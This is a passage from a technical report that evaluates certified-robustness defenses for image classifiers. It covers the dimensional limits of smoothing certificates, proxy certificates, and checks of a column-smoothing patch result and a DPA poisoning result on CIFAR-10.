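The table shows the results of both formulas for L-infinity attacks, with σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 99% and 1%. They are in brightness levels, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness).

| Image | Color values (d) | Gaussian certificate | Ceiling for any independent noise |
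|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 5.4 levels | 16.3 levels |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.8 levels | 2.3 levels |

The ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values, so its certificate is a seventh as large. An ordinary image file stores whole brightness levels, so an attacker who edits the file can't change a value by less than one level. The Gaussian certificate for the ImageNet picture covers only changes smaller than that, so it rules out no attack on the file.

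Cohen and colleagues suggested that larger images tolerate more noise because neighboring pixels carry much of the same information. Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs at widths of 8, 16 and 32 pixels. The larger versions got larger certificates, even for p above 2, because the base classifier made fewer mistakes under noise. But large images usually come with harder tasks. When Kumar and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at the same noise level, the certificates shrank almost as fast as the formula predicts. Changing the shape of the noise didn't help either, because the vote shares depended almost entirely on its variance.

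They suggested adapting the noise to each input, but according to *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), a 2022 proof showed that this suffers from the same curse of dimensionality. The 2024 paper instead smooths in lower-dimensional spaces and proves an L2 certificate for the full image. Converting an L2 certificate to L-infinity still means dividing its radius by √d, so the problem in the table remains.

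The ceiling has little effect on L1 certificates. Raising every value by ε has an L1 size of εd, so even small changes spread over the whole image add up to a large L1 size. In the formula, the exponent of d becomes negative for p = 1, so the ceiling rises with image size. For the ImageNet picture it is about 1,370, far above the L1 size of 1.38 that Laplace noise certifies with the same σ and votes.

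One of Kumar and colleagues' bounds does apply to L1. If the defender draws the noise uniformly from all changes with an L1 size of at most b, no certificate can reach 2b/d. This noise changes each value by about b/d on average, so the limit is about twice the average noise per value and doesn't fall with image size if that average stays the same.

Certificates that split the input among votes avoid the ceiling for a different reason. They add no noise, and the proof only counts how many votes the attack reaches. In column smoothing, for example, enlarging a 32-pixel image sevenfold, along with its 5-pixel patch and 4-pixel strips, raises the share of strips the patch touches only from 25% (8 of 32) to 28% (62 of 224). DPA's formula doesn't include image size. However, these methods can't certify against an attack that reaches more than half the votes, such as a faint change to every pixel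 in column smoothing.

### What the guarantee costs

An evaluator should compare the defense's clean accuracy with that of the best undefended network for the same task, and count every network run needed for a certified answer. Cullen and colleagues note that papers rarely compare the resources that different methods require. Smoothing needs many runs, which can be done in parallel on many graphics cards. Interval bounds need only one pass, but they take much more memory and restrict the network's design. The annual VNN-COMP competition compares interval-style methods under controlled conditions but doesn't include smoothing.

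Using fewer noisy copies saves computation but reduces the largest radii that can be certified. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculate that using 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies reduces the average radius only slightly. The reduction is greatest for images with nearly unanimous votes. At 99.9% confidence, 100,000 copies that all agree support a radius of 3.8σ, while 1,000 support 2.5σ.

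Their method applies smoothing to models that answer questions about images. A second model judges whether each answer is harmful, and its verdicts serve as votes. The proof allows the judge to make mistakes but assumes that it errs equally often in both directions. Suppose a judge misses 10% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one. If 48% of the answers are harmless, the judge counts 53.2% as harmless, and the system could certify "harmless" even though most answers are harmful. An evaluator should ask for both of the judge's error rates.

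Zargarbashi and colleagues save more by replacing most certificates with a cheap approximation, which they call a proxy certificate.

1. Collect a few hundred unlabeled images from the same source as future inputs, and run the full smoothing certificate on each.
2. Choose a score threshold that the network rarely exceeds on a noisy copy of an image that failed certification.
3. For a new image, use 50 noisy copies to choose the answer. Approve the answer if the network's score for it on one more copy exceeds the threshold.

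On ImageNet at L2 size 0.14, the proxy took 51 runs per image instead of 2,000. It approved 56.1% of images, compared with 70.1% for full smoothing, and certified accuracy fell from 56.1% to 48.5%. Running the full certificate whenever the proxy rejected an image raised the approved share to 72.4%, but took an average of 829 runs per image. That share is higher than full smoothing's because it includes some false approvals.

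The proxy replaces the guarantee for each image with a guarantee that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will be approved even though an attack within the stated size has changed their answer. That 5% is a share of all inputs, including those the proxy rejects. At size 0.5 it approved only 29.0% of images, so the guarantee would allow up to 17% of its approvals to be false. The measured rates of false approval were lower, at 2.3% of all inputs for size 0.14 and 0.3% for size 0.5.

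An attacker who can choose which images to submit may concentrate on those the proxy wrongly approves. The false approvals may also fall mostly in one class. The guarantee no longer holds if the clean inputs stop resembling the calibration images. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

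The savings disappear for larger attacks. An attack can push a score over the threshold, so the threshold must be set to allow fewer than 5% false approvals on clean images. With σ = 0.5, the formula for Gaussian noise lowers the allowance to 2.7% for attacks of size 0.14, 0.4% for size 0.5 and less than 0.1% for size 0.75. A few hundred calibration images can't establish a rate below 0.1%, and there are no results for the standalone proxy at size 0.75.

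### Matching the threat model to the feared attack

A certificate measured in one L-p norm may cover very little in another. Cullen and colleagues show that an L-p certificate of size r also covers attacks of size r measured with a smaller p. For a larger value q, it covers attacks only up to size r · d^(1/q − 1/p), where d is the number of input dimensions. An L2 certificate of 0.5 therefore covers L-infinity attacks of up to 2.3 brightness levels on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.3 levels on an ImageNet image.

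A certificate's size should also be judged against other distances. Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate of size 2 could span a whole cluster of ordinary images or contain no other image. An evaluator can measure the distances between clean images of different classes, and the size of the feared attack, in the same unit as the certificate.

Defenders can answer that partial protection is still an improvement, and that researchers write for experts who understand the limits. Cullen and colleagues respond that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other protections. Partial protection also isn't always an improvement, because a classifier certified against one attack can be weaker than an ordinary classifier against another, as column smoothing was under a faint attack on every pixel. An evaluator should also test the defended classifier against likely attacks outside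 the threat model.

### Checking a patch result and a poisoning result

The table applies these checks to two of the group's results on CIFAR-10. The patch result uses column smoothing with four-pixel strips, and the poisoning result uses DPA with 50 partitions.

| Check | Column smoothing, 5-by-5 patch | DPA, ten changes to the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 57.6% | 46.4% |
| Certified answers that are right | at least 78% | at least 61% |
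| Sampling error | none | none |
| Largest possible certificate | 13-by-13 patch | 25 changes |
| Clean accuracy | 83.8%, about 9 points below an undefended network | 70.2%, at least 20 points below |
| Network runs per answer | 32 | 50 |
| Attack covered | one patch with any content | ten insertions or removals, or five altered images |

The figures for the share of certified answers that are right are lower limits, because the reported results don't include how many wrong answers had certificates. Column smoothing got 57.6% of images right with a certificate and 16.2% wrong. If all the wrong answers also had certificates, 73.8% of images would have certified answers, and 78% of those answers would be right. The same calculation gives 61% for DPA.

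The patch result works well for its stated purpose, and some certificates remain valid if the patch is slightly larger than expected. The main drawback is that more than 40% of images have no certificate for a correct answer. The result is useful if the operator can send uncertified images to a person.

The poisoning result is also sound if the code meets the proof's conditions. A real attack may change fewer answers, because each certificate is computed as if the attacker aimed all ten changes at one image. But the loss of accuracy is severe, and certified accuracy drops to 19.4% at 20 changes. The guarantee is therefore worth the lost accuracy only if the builder can otherwise limit an attacker to about ten of the 50,000 samples.
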